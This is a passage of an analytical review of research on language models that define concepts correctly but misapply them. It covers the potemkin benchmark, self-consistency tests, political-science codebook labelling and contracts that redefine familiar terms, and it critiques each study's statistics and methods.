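| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The first two columns of figures give the same result on different scales. Classification is a yes-or-no question, and a model that guessed would get half the answers wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the share of wrong answers:

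potemkin rate for classifying = 2 × (share of wrong answers) = 2 × 0.275 = 0.55

Doubling the errors makes sense if a model knows the answer to some questions and tosses a coin for the rest, because it will get half of its coin tosses wrong. The doubled figure is then the share of questions on which it guessed. On that assumption, the models knew the answer 45 per cent of the time and guessed the other 55 per cent. Real models may not work like that, but the figure still shows how close they came to guessing.

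The doubled rate is easy to misread. The caption to the main results describes the potemkin rate as the percentage of questions that a model answers incorrectly, so a hurried reader will conclude that models misclassified 55 per cent of the examples. Doubling also distorts comparisons across the tests. The overall potemkin rates are 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing, which makes classifying look hardest, although models gave the smallest share of wrong answers on it. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classifying rate, so halving the other two would be a mistake.

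The main table in the conference version lists an overall classification rate of 0.44, which is probably a misprint. The seven models' rates average 0.55, and the detailed results in the same version also give 0.55.

### What the averages hide

Averaging the seven models' plain error rates within each subject gives a less uniform picture.

| Subject | Classifying: wrong (%) | Generating: wrong (%) | Editing: wrong (%) |
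|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

In game theory, the models were fairly good at recognising a concept and very poor at building an example of it. With psychological biases, they were better at building examples than at recognising the concept. If models that define concepts correctly had one general inability to use them, we would expect the order of difficulty to be more similar across the two fields.

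The extra conditions probably explain part of the game theory result. Building a table of payoffs with exactly the required number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, without repeating a number, takes careful arithmetic and some trial and error. A student who understood Pareto optimality well could fail at it without scratch paper. Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether their tasks were too hard for people and decided that they weren't, based on selected errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. In one very convincing example, Mistral Instruct, a model outside the main seven, offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme (a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds). But selected errors can't show how people would have scored on the whole set.

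Some of the rates also come from small samples. The generation test used one response for each concept and model, so each model had at most nine attempts in game theory. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed all of theirs, which the paper reports as a rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero. Nine attempts are too few for that much certainty, since a model that failed 72 per cent of the time would fail all nine about once in twenty. Editing has more data, but 630 of its 791 labels come from game theory, so its overall figure of 0.40 mostly reflects nine concepts.

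The labels for psychological biases raise a different difficulty, because reasonable people could disagree about some of them. In one post, a 19-year-old man describes a girlfriend who guards her phone and rarely talks about herself, and says he is tormented by not knowing what is going on. Three psychologists had to judge whether he showed naive cynicism, and whether he showed the spotlight effect, which is the tendency to overestimate how much others notice you. The majority decided each label. Three yes-or-no answers always produce a majority, so a two-to-one split counted as much as a unanimous verdict.

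The psychologists also had a definition on the screen, which said that in naive cynicism people assume others are selfish while considering themselves relatively unbiased. The shorter definition in the paper's list of concepts leaves out the part about how people see themselves. The classification question, as Mancoridis and colleagues describe it, only names the concept, so a model that relied on the shorter definition could disagree with the psychologists while still using the concept as it had defined it. This may explain some of the 35 per cent of wrong answers, though probably not most of them.

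Even fewer people judged each example that the models generated about biases. According to the appendix, six psychologists each rated two concepts for each of seven models. That makes 84 ratings for 77 responses, or just over one per response, which is hardly enough for the majority verdict that the main text mentions.

Mancoridis and colleagues did test one objection by experiment. A teacher might want to see a student apply a definition a few times before accepting it as proof of understanding. They simulated stricter entrance tests, in which a model had to give a correct definition and also classify up to four examples correctly. A model that passed the entrance test was counted as understanding the concept if it then answered ten further questions. Models met that standard 19 per cent of the time when the entrance test was the definition alone, and 40 per cent of the time when it also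 included four examples.

The paper calls this a modest gain, but ten right answers in a row are hard to get. A model that classified every example with the same 72.5 per cent accuracy would manage it only about 4 per cent of the time. The simulation left out models that did no better than chance, which raises the pass rate somewhat, but 19 per cent still suggests that models handle some concepts well and others badly. A user can therefore learn more from a few test questions about a particular term than from the overall error rate.

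### Whether a model accepts its own examples

A model that defines a concept correctly and then answers a question about it wrongly could have a private but consistent misunderstanding, like a person who thinks every haiku is 5-8-5. It could also be treating the same concept differently from one request to the next. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for this second possibility, which they call incoherence.

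Nine models, the original seven and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, each wrote five true and five false examples of every concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether its own example was an instance of the concept. It was a mismatch if, for instance, a model wrote a pair of words as a slant rhyme and then said that they weren't one. The score is twice the share of mismatches, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than chance.

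GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself on about 100 of its 320 examples, while o3-mini scored 0.03, or about five examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 in game theory, no better than chance.

The test needs no answer key, so disputed labels can't affect it. But it can't detect a consistent mistake. A model that defined haikus as 5-8-5, wrote them that way, and then labeled them correct would get a perfect score.

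Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence as well as incorrect understanding. Their figures don't fit this conclusion very well. The table shows the incoherence scores beside the classification rates and the results of the automated test described below, all on the doubled scale.

| Model | Classifying | Incoherence | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
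| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | not tested | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | not tested | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Incoherence explains cases like the ABAB poem, where GPT-4o's later answer contradicted its own choice of word, but many of the other errors must have a different source. If incoherence caused most of the misuse, the least coherent models should have misused concepts most often. GPT-4o and Claude were by far the least coherent, but they classified examples slightly better than most of the others. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself, yet it got 23.5 per cent of classifications and 52 per cent of edits wrong. Seven models are too few to establish whether incoherence caused most of the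 misuse.

### The automated test and its lower bound

The 32 concepts required a lot of hand labelling, so Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs none. They gave each model questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they had it write and answer five more questions on the same concept, then grade each answer in a new query. Since a model might approve every answer, they also had it write a version of each with a subtle error and grade that too. They counted a mismatch when the model rejected an answer it had written as correct or accepted one it had written as incorrect.

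In the researchers' example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers, and answered that the two people were third cousins. When the researchers showed Claude this answer in a new query, Claude rejected it, although it was correct. The brothers' children were first cousins, so the father and mother were second cousins, and the two people at the reunion were third cousins.

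The overall rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, so models disagreed with themselves on 31 per cent of the gradings. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of mistakes because every mismatch contains at least one. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer was wrong or, as with the cousins, the answer was right and the model graded it wrongly. A model can also give a wrong answer and then approve it, and the rate does not count these mistakes.

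This reasoning is sound for mistakes in general, but it doesn't establish a minimum for *misunderstandings*. The grading instructions required everything in an accepted answer to be correct, including the reasoning, so a model could reject a right conclusion because of a clumsy step. It could also miss an error that it had deliberately made subtle, which may only show a lack of care. That might be why o3-mini, which accepted nearly all its own examples in the incoherence test, disagreed with itself on 33 per cent of the gradings here.

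### Newer models

All of these models are long superseded. No one appears to have published a rerun of the 32 concepts on models from 2026, so the current rates are unknown.

The nearest thing to a rerun uses visual puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the design to ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 on 400 of the puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle in the ordinary way, a model had to:

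- define the rule by writing a computer program that carries it out;
- say which of five new pairs of grids followed the rule;
- invent a new pair that followed it;
- repair a pair that broke it;
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

Each task used a new context window. Software checked the answers, including the definition, which had to give the right grid on hundreds of examples. This is a much stricter test than reading a paragraph and judging it correct.

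The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way, MiniMax 73 per cent and Kimi 63 per cent. Each of the five models passed all the extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that passed each of five unrelated tasks 90 per cent of the time would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues report a baseline of this kind beside their results. They also found that when a model had written a correct program for a puzzle, it frequently contradicted its own rule in the other tasks, which is close to the original finding but on much stronger models.

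A model has just worked out the rules here from a few grids, whereas it learned what a haiku is from countless texts. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning settings, which may have lowered their scores. Results varied between runs too: GPT-5.4 passed everything on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 were the same, so many of its failures in each run did not recur in the other.

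*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials. The two failures are only anecdotal evidence, but in both, the model stated a rule correctly at the first stage and then dropped or distorted it when rewriting the rules for use.

### Two similar designs

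*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on their own explanations. Each model explained a concept at length, wrote multiple-choice questions based only on that explanation, and later answered the questions without seeing the explanation. The test covered 20 concepts from each of 14 academic subjects, with 20 questions per concept, including three rewordings of each original question.

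They report a significant gap between the quality of the explanations and the accuracy of the answers. Compared with MMLU-Pro, an established test of the same subjects, the models' scores dropped most in subjects where they had been high, such as biology and psychology. They take this as a sign of limited understanding, but the questions are probably part of the cause. Their sample question asks for the key characteristics of graph theory. Five of the ten options are correct, and the model must select all five. One of these is that the field began with Euler's solution to the Königsberg bridge problem. This is a true historical fact, but a careful student might not call it a characteristic of graph theory. The model also wrote the answer key, so a correct answer can be marked wrong if the key contains a mistake.

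The method also doesn't check whether the explanation was right. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro say that a low score can come from a bad explanation, a bad question or weak reasoning. So unlike the potemkin benchmark, the method can't isolate cases where a model defines a concept correctly and then misuses it.

Their figures on rewording are more encouraging than their summary of them. For each question and its three rewordings, they calculated a consistency score:

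consistency = 1 − (number of different answers − 1) / 4

Four identical answers score 1, and if one differs, the score is 0.75. GPT-4o averaged 0.95, so it changed its answer on at most one question in five. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the least consistent model, averaged 0.85. So most of the wrong answers probably didn't result from chance differences in wording.

The idea behind both designs is older. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposed that a model's ability to produce good text or images may not depend on being equally able to understand them. Experiments with language and images strongly supported the idea, though the results varied with the task. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (Ananya) reports that GPT-4 and other models in the study frequently failed to answer questions about AI-generated text or images. Nouha Dziri, one of the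 researchers, called this a paradox because people have to understand something before they can write correctly about it.

That experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since its models are even older than those in the potemkin benchmark. It does have the advantage, for studying documents, that the model has the passage in its context window when it answers questions, so a wrong answer is a misreading of supplied text. However, the study didn't first check whether the model could define the terms in the passage.

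### Short examples instead of documents

Most items in the potemkin benchmark are a few lines long, such as a pair of words, a stanza or a small table of payoffs. The Reddit posts come closest to documents, and models made the most errors when classifying them, at 35 per cent. The posts also have the most doubtful labels, so the high error rate may not mean that models do worse as texts get longer and messier.

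The benchmark's questions also name the concept to consider, as in "is this an example of the sunk cost fallacy?" When someone asks for a summary of a paper, the model has to work out which ideas matter and what field they belong to. The model went wrong at that step with the biologist's paper on sequence alignment. But a document can also make the task easier by explaining its terms. We therefore can't infer from the rates of 27.5 and 40 per cent how often a model will misdescribe a paper, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

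The benchmark also uses all 32 concepts in their usual sense, so a model that carefully applied its own definition would nearly always be right. But when a document redefines a familiar word, the model goes wrong by applying the definition it knows.

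## Political science codebooks: matching a definition without following it

Political scientists routinely redefine familiar words. Before they count protests or riots in thousands of news reports, they write a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for assigning texts to it. Human coders, or increasingly a language model, then label each text. The researcher puts the codebook into the prompt along with the text, so the model has the right definition in its context window, whereas a model writing an ordinary summary may have only the usual meaning. If a model that has the codebook still applies the usual meaning of "riot", a missing definition can't be the reason.

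### Four meanings of "protest"

The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protest events in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for turning news reports into records of political events, excludes these rallies from its protest category. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the CCC and CAMEO codebooks with those of ACE, a programme for extracting information from text, and ACLED, a dataset on conflict and protest.

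| Does it count as a protest? | CCC | CAMEO | ACE | ACLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd supporting a policy | Yes, as a "rally" | No, it is "diplomatic cooperation" | Not mentioned | No |
| Violence by the protesters | Yes | Yes, as a riot | Yes | No |
| Minimum size | None | None stated | "A large number" | Three people |
| A labour strike | Not recorded | Yes | Yes | Only with a demonstration |

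If a group of angry young people smashes shop windows, the event may count as a protest under ACE's codebook but cannot under ACLED's. Both definitions are valid because the codebooks serve different research.

Whether a codebook excludes violent events can reverse a finding. *What is a protest anyway?* uses simulated data in which a peaceful protest raises the outcome by 1 and a violent event lowers it by 5. About 14 per cent of documents describe a peaceful protest and 5 per cent a violent event. If the codebook doesn't mention violence, coders label both as protests, and the estimated effect is roughly 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × (−5), or −0.56. More accurate coding wouldn't help, since the coders are already following the codebook. A model that ignored a codebook's exclusion of violent events would produce the same labels, but researchers could then correct the estimate with a sample of accurate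 human labels.

The paper tests no real models. It raises the practical concern that a model supplies a plausible label without asking the awkward questions human coders ask, such as whether strikes count.

### Seven tests of codebook reading

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) introduced seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook and applied them to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Llama-8B and OLMo-7B. These models were small even in 2024, and their scores are now out of date.

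The tests used the codebook of BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan with 12 categories. The codebook has its own definition of a riot. It defines one as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent, but normally neither side can be a state force. It therefore classifies a mob beating up police officers as a "violent political demonstration".

Four of the tests need no human-labelled texts. They check whether a model:

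- answers only with labels from the codebook;
- gives the right label for a definition copied word for word from the codebook;
- gives the right label for the codebook's own examples;
- gives the same answers when the categories come in a different order.

Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-8B did well on everything except order, which affected all four models. Halterman and Keith dropped OLMo-7B because it did so badly, and Mistral-NeMo-12B because its slight advantage didn't justify the extra computing.

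Recognising a copied definition takes less knowledge than defining "riot" in an empty chat, because the prompt already contains the same sentence with its label beside it. The model only has to find the match and copy the label, so this test can't replace asking the model to define the term.

In the other three tests, the model has to *use* the codebook. For one of them, Halterman and Keith added a note saying that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added a sentence to the document expressing support for elephants. Combining the original and altered versions of the category and the document gives four cases.

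| | Original codebook | Codebook with the elephant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original document | The label applies | The label applies |
| Document that mentions elephants | The label applies | The label doesn't apply |

A model passes the test only if it labels all four cases correctly. It has to read the rule about elephants, because nothing it has learned about political violence involves them. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B both did poorly. Some of their failures may be ordinary labelling errors, because a model that mislabels the original document fails the test even if it handles the elephant correctly. With the unaltered codebook, Mistral-7B labelled only 49 per cent of the BFRS texts correctly.

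Halterman and Keith also changed the label names. In one test they replaced each name with a meaningless one such as LABEL_1, and in another they shuffled the names so that each appeared beside a different category's definition. Neither change would affect a model that used only the definitions. Both models got worse, which suggests that they had relied partly on what words like "riot" and "terrorism" usually mean.

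They also removed parts of the codebook from Mistral-7B's prompt to see which parts helped. The model did best with the full codebook. But once most of the clarifications and examples were gone, it scored higher when they also removed the definitions and left only the label names. This suggests that Mistral-7B got little out of a one-sentence definition, though one model and one codebook aren't enough to conclude that definitions are harmful.

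### What the errors looked like

Halterman and Keith read samples of Mistral-7B's answers, which usually came with explanations. One news report described heavy gunfire at an army post two days after a Taliban deadline passed. Mistral-7B labelled it an "attack on state", a category that in BFRS covers only attacks by another country's armed forces. Its explanation repeated the part of the definition about attacks on Pakistani territory aimed at the state, but also included the fact that non-state fighters had carried out the attack. Halterman and Keith point out that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but this one contains a fact that rules out the label.

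Another case comes from the Manifesto Project, whose coders sort sentences from party manifestos by policy. A party had promised more financial support for university students from poor families. Mistral-7B answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE", although the codebook explicitly excludes education from the welfare category. The hedged answer included the correct label, but the label listed first fits the usual sense of "welfare", which includes help for poor students.

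Sometimes a single word seems to have been enough to determine the label. A report on about three dozen people supporting the impeachment of Donald Trump used the word "rally", and Mistral-7B chose RALLY where the human coders had chosen DEMONSTRATION. Halterman and Keith blame the matching word. I find this example less convincing than the welfare one, but only because the CCC codebook is unclear about some of its boundaries. The two researchers disagreed with the human label in 10 per cent of their CCC sample.

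A model can also get the right answer by matching a label to words in the text. Mistral-7B correctly chose PEACE for a line in which Plaid Cymru, a Welsh party, supported "peaceful negotiations over destructive warfare". A good score on texts like that doesn't show whether the model used the definition.

### A higher score without closer reading

Halterman and Keith scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "riot" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of actual riots that the model finds).

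F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mistral-7B's precision on riots was 0.83, but it missed two-thirds of the riots, so its recall was 0.33 and its F1 was 0.47. The overall score averages the categories, giving common ones more weight.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, raised Mistral-7B's overall F1 on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.82. The training set had nearly 21,000 texts, each with the codebook and the correct label. The gains were smaller for CCC (0.65 to 0.72) and for the manifestos (0.15 to 0.38, still a poor score).

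The fine-tuned models did badly on codebooks that weren't in their training. Halterman and Keith suspected that the models had merely adapted to the codebooks they were trained on and hadn't learned to follow codebooks in general.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues tested this directly on the same three datasets in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026). They moved every definition to a different label, then checked whether each answer matched the new pairing or the original. The table gives Mistral-7B's results before fine-tuning, averaged over ten rearrangements.

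| Dataset | Followed the new pairing (%) | Kept the original label (%) | Matched neither (%) | Invalid answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| BFRS | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

On BFRS, about two-thirds of the answers fitted neither the original pairing nor the new one. The rearranged codebook seems to have confused the model, which wasn't simply using the usual meanings. After fine-tuning on BFRS, Mistral-7B kept the original label 29 percentage points more often but followed the new pairing about as often as before. It had learned how the human coders labelled texts, so a researcher who later revised the definitions might still get the old labels.

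Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times as large, followed the new pairing for 24.5 per cent of texts in each of CCC and BFRS, and for none of the manifesto sentences. However, this test was smaller and used one rearrangement.

Worked examples had much more influence. When Mishra and colleagues added similar texts to the prompt with their original labels, Mistral-7B's F1 under the rearranged definitions was about 0.02. Relabelling the examples to match those definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset.

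### When definitions do help

Definitions can still improve how models label text. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) used a codebook based on CAMEO in which small differences of wording matter. Staging a hunger strike counts as a protest, announcing one as a threat, and ending one as an act of yielding. Four open models averaged an F1 of 0.46 with label names alone, 0.57 with short definitions, and 0.63 with added examples and rules for difficult cases.

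The models could also work from definitions when the label names were meaningless. In that case, the fullest codebook gave an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.15 for a prompt that had examples but no full definitions. With shuffled names, the fullest codebook's score fell to 0.08, so familiar names in the wrong places lowered the score far more than meaningless names did. Some of that drop may come from the prompts, because He and colleagues left original label names in parts of the instructions, which made the shuffled codebook contradict itself.

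They found that reversing the order of the fullest codebook changed 21 per cent of the answers but left accuracy almost the same, at 0.619 before and 0.625 after. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed this instability.

One can object that it is strange to ask anyone to follow shuffled definitions. A person who read that "contradiction" means a statement that must be true would probably suspect a typo. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 reacted similarly. Given plainly wrong definitions of terms from logic, it pointed out the conflict and declined to answer, which is arguably better than obeying.

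Mohammadi and colleagues also tried every possible pairing of labels and definitions with GPT-4, Llama-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B. One task was to decide whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct pairing and averaged 0.74 with the wrong pairings.

The paper's discussion of these results treats such drops as evidence that models generally put the supplied definitions first, but its abstract calls their use of definitions "neither guaranteed nor consistent". The scores support the abstract. The paper's worked example counts following a shuffled definition as an error, so a model that followed the definitions should have scored very badly. With three equally common labels, it would score 0 on the three wrong pairings that swap two labels and −0.5 on the two that move all three, for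 an average of −0.2. GPT-4 scored 0.74, so it was mostly using the labels in their usual senses.

Supplied definitions had more effect on specialised material. GPT-4's score for classifying posts about mental health fell from 0.35 to 0.17 when the pairings were wrong. Compared with giving no definitions, correct expert definitions raised its score on those posts from 0.41 to 0.46 but lowered its score on the logic task from 0.86 to 0.80. The drop on the logic task fits the odd result from Mistral-7B's stripped-down codebook. A short definition may hurt performance when a model already handles the term well.

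### Asking for the model's own definition

Mohammadi and colleagues also had models write definitions, but gave them labelled examples similar to each text, so the results don't show how a model would define a term unaided. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar each explanation was to the definitions behind six collections of online comments. These explanations are prior glosses, meaning the models wrote them without seeing the document.

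Models whose definitions of toxicity were closer to a collection's own tended to label its comments more accurately. The correlation was moderate, at 0.41 after allowing for differences between the collections. A model's definition can be sensible for toxicity in general and still be a poor guide to a particular collection. One collection's definition, for online games, covers any disruptive behaviour, while others require an attack on a protected group. This resembles the biologist's problem, in which the definition is defensible but the classification is wrong, though here the error arises because the model and the collection define toxicity differently.

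Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8 per cent of the errors that models made when they had just the name of the task. Casanova and colleagues also supplied definitions from the wrong collection. The models' answers shifted to match, but their stated confidence didn't fall, so readers couldn't tell from it that the definition was unsuitable.

### Newer models on party manifestos

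The Manifesto Project's categories are still hard for much newer models. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) had eight models assign sentences in 32 languages to 56 categories, grouped into seven broad policy areas. The table shows results for the four stronger models on the same 30,000 sentences.

| Model | Correct category (%) | Correct policy area (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4 | 65.4 |
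| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41.3 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 30.9 | 53.1 |

These scores can't be compared directly with Mistral-7B's F1 of 0.15, since the texts and the measure differ. The models also ran with little or no reasoning and were given each sentence without its context. More importantly, the prompt listed the category titles with some rules and eight examples, but not the full definitions, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a model failed to follow a definition it had been given.

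People find the scheme difficult too. Li and Fang recalculated results from an older study and found that human coders matched the official category 47 per cent of the time on a British text and 60 per cent on one from New Zealand. The 48 per cent score came from different texts, but the human results make it look less like a failure peculiar to models.

The scheme has a category for support for an "anti-growth economy", but every model's most frequent mistake was to file such sentences under environmental protection. The stronger GPT, Gemini and Qwen models did this more often than the cheaper ones, for 60 to 64 per cent of the sentences compared with 38 to 51 per cent.

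## Contracts that give familiar words their own meaning

Political scientists put their codebook in the prompt with the text they want labelled. But a contract defines its terms in one place and uses them throughout, so a model given a single clause may never see the definition that governs it. Wu and Xiao tested how models perform without that definition and how much they improve with it.

The distribution agreement limits "Trademarks" to a list in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Given only the reporting clause, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered that the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. That answer sounds sensible because looking after trademarks, in the usual meaning of the word, includes watching for lookalikes. When it also had the definition, the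 model answered that the duty covers only the listed names.

A lawyer might argue that a lookalike infringes one of the listed names and so belongs in the report. Another example is less open to dispute. A contract defines "Term" as the period from the Signing Date to the End Date, and the question is how long the required insurance must stay in force. GPT-5.6 Terra again answered correctly only with the definition.

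Wu and Xiao attribute such errors to knowledge that writers expect their readers to have. Whoever drafted the reporting clause expected readers to know the contract's definitions, so didn't repeat them. A model given only the clause has to rely mostly on general usage. Wu and Xiao are right that nothing in the clause shows that the meaning is narrow, but the capital T in "Trademarks" is a common sign that the contract defines the term somewhere, and a careful lawyer would look for the definition. The models in these tests had to pick an answer and couldn't ask for it.

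Even if a user uploads the whole contract, the model may not receive the definition if the system gives it only the passages that a search returns. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on contracts, only 29 to 44 per cent of the sets of passages included the relevant definition.

### The questions and the models

The experiments use four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with four options.

| Set | Source of the local meanings | Questions |
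|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Vocabularies that Wu and Xiao designed for a trading desk and a restaurant group | 761 |
| Contracts | CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts | 1,500, chosen from 6,529 |
| Reddit | Glossaries of 35 online communities, such as gamers who call a player who absorbs hits a "tank" | 1,391 |
| Exchange | Documentation of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange | 379 |

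A language model drafted most of the questions and answer keys. Wu and Xiao then had chat models answer each question with and without the definition. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the contract questions. DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, answered the synthetic and Reddit questions, and all three models answered the exchange questions. DeepSeek Flash was V4 for the synthetic set and V4.1 for everything later.

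The synthetic set gives the clearest evidence because Wu and Xiao chose the misleading words in advance. They gave some common words a new meaning, invented other words, and left a third group with their usual meaning. They treat the Reddit and exchange results as exploratory because the sources often allow more than one answer.

### Familiar words mislead more than invented ones

Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 28.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra on 18.2 per cent of the 456 synthetic questions that both answered. Error rates varied greatly with the type of word.

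| Type of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash: wrong (%) | GPT-6 Astra: wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common word in its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8 | 4.2 |

GPT-6 Astra answered 87 per cent of the questions about invented words correctly, presumably by working from the surrounding text. It made nearly three times as many errors on redefined common words, where it had the same kind of help but the familiar meaning pointed to a wrong option. If the errors came only from missing information, the invented words should have been at least as hard, because a model can't have learned anything about them in training.

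GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, made fewer errors than DeepSeek V4 Flash on every type of word, but its advantage was smallest on redefined words, whose usual meaning is misleading. It made 17 per cent fewer errors on those words, compared with 72 per cent fewer on words used in their usual meaning. The 72 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on only 6 errors by GPT-6 Astra.

Asking a second model would not have caught most of the errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78 per cent of the synthetic questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with an expected 29 per cent if their errors were unrelated. Faulty answer keys, which would mark sensible answers from both models as wrong, can't explain much of the overlap in the synthetic set, because GPT-6 Astra's error rate fell to 1.8 per cent once it had a definition.

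### The model's own definition against the document's

For a user who checks a model by asking it to define a term, the most relevant experiment is the one in which Wu and Xiao varied where the definition came from. Each model answered the same questions with no definition and with three kinds of definition text:

- the source definition, in the document's or glossary's own words;
- a drafted gloss, a short explanation that a model wrote from the source;
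- a prior gloss, the answering model's own explanation of the term, written with a hint about the subject area but without the source.

The table gives the percentage of right answers. The brackets show how many wrong answers the added text corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the synthetic questions, and V4.1 Flash answered the others.

| Text added to the prompt | Synthetic (761 questions) | Reddit glossary terms (851) | Exchange terms with a source entry (250) |
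|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 65.7 | 67.2 |
| Source definition | 96.6 (209 fixed, 6 broken) | 93.2 (243, 9) | 94.0 (70, 3) |
| Drafted gloss | 94.9 (196, 6) | 79.0 (171, 58) | 76.0 (42, 20) |
| Prior gloss | 70.8 (86, 79) | 61.6 (82, 117) | 74.0 (40, 23) |

On the synthetic questions, the source definition raised accuracy from 70 to 97 per cent, while the model's own definition raised it only to 71. The model's own definition changed the outcome on 165 questions, but it corrected only slightly more wrong answers than it introduced. On the Reddit questions, it introduced more wrong answers than it corrected.

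One explanation is that a model may pick up from the passage that a word is being used oddly, but is more likely to ignore that evidence when the prompt confidently states the word's usual meaning. Wu and Xiao didn't test this explanation, and adding almost any text to the prompt would probably change some answers.

The researchers also didn't grade the prior glosses. The experiment therefore provides definitions and wrong answers from the same model, but it doesn't show how many of the definitions correctly gave the word's usual meaning. With common words, most probably did.

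The result also doesn't apply to every bad summary. The biologist's paper uses "sequence alignment" in its usual sense, so a correct definition given beforehand would match the paper's usage and might well have prevented the error. Such a definition doesn't help when the document has changed the term's meaning, and a user who doesn't know the document can't tell whether it has.

The synthetic questions made the source definition look better than it was, because many of the right options shared words with the definitions. Wu and Xiao wrote a simple rule that picks the option with the most words in common with the drafted gloss, and it answered 69 per cent of the 456 shared questions correctly. They therefore looked separately at 180 questions where word overlap with any of the three texts didn't single out one option. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 62 per cent of these right with no definition, 91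 per cent with the source definition, 88 per cent with the drafted gloss and 54 per cent with its own definition. The gap between the source definition and the model's own is therefore wider on questions where shared words don't point to an answer.

Wu and Xiao tried to predict which words would cause trouble by comparing each word's two definitions. They turned each definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between the two lists. In the synthetic vocabulary, this distance separated redefined words from ordinary ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. It was much worse at predicting how often the source definition would repair a wrong answer. The correlation was 0.45 in the synthetic set, 0.18 on Reddit and slightly negative for the exchange, where only 57 terms were available.

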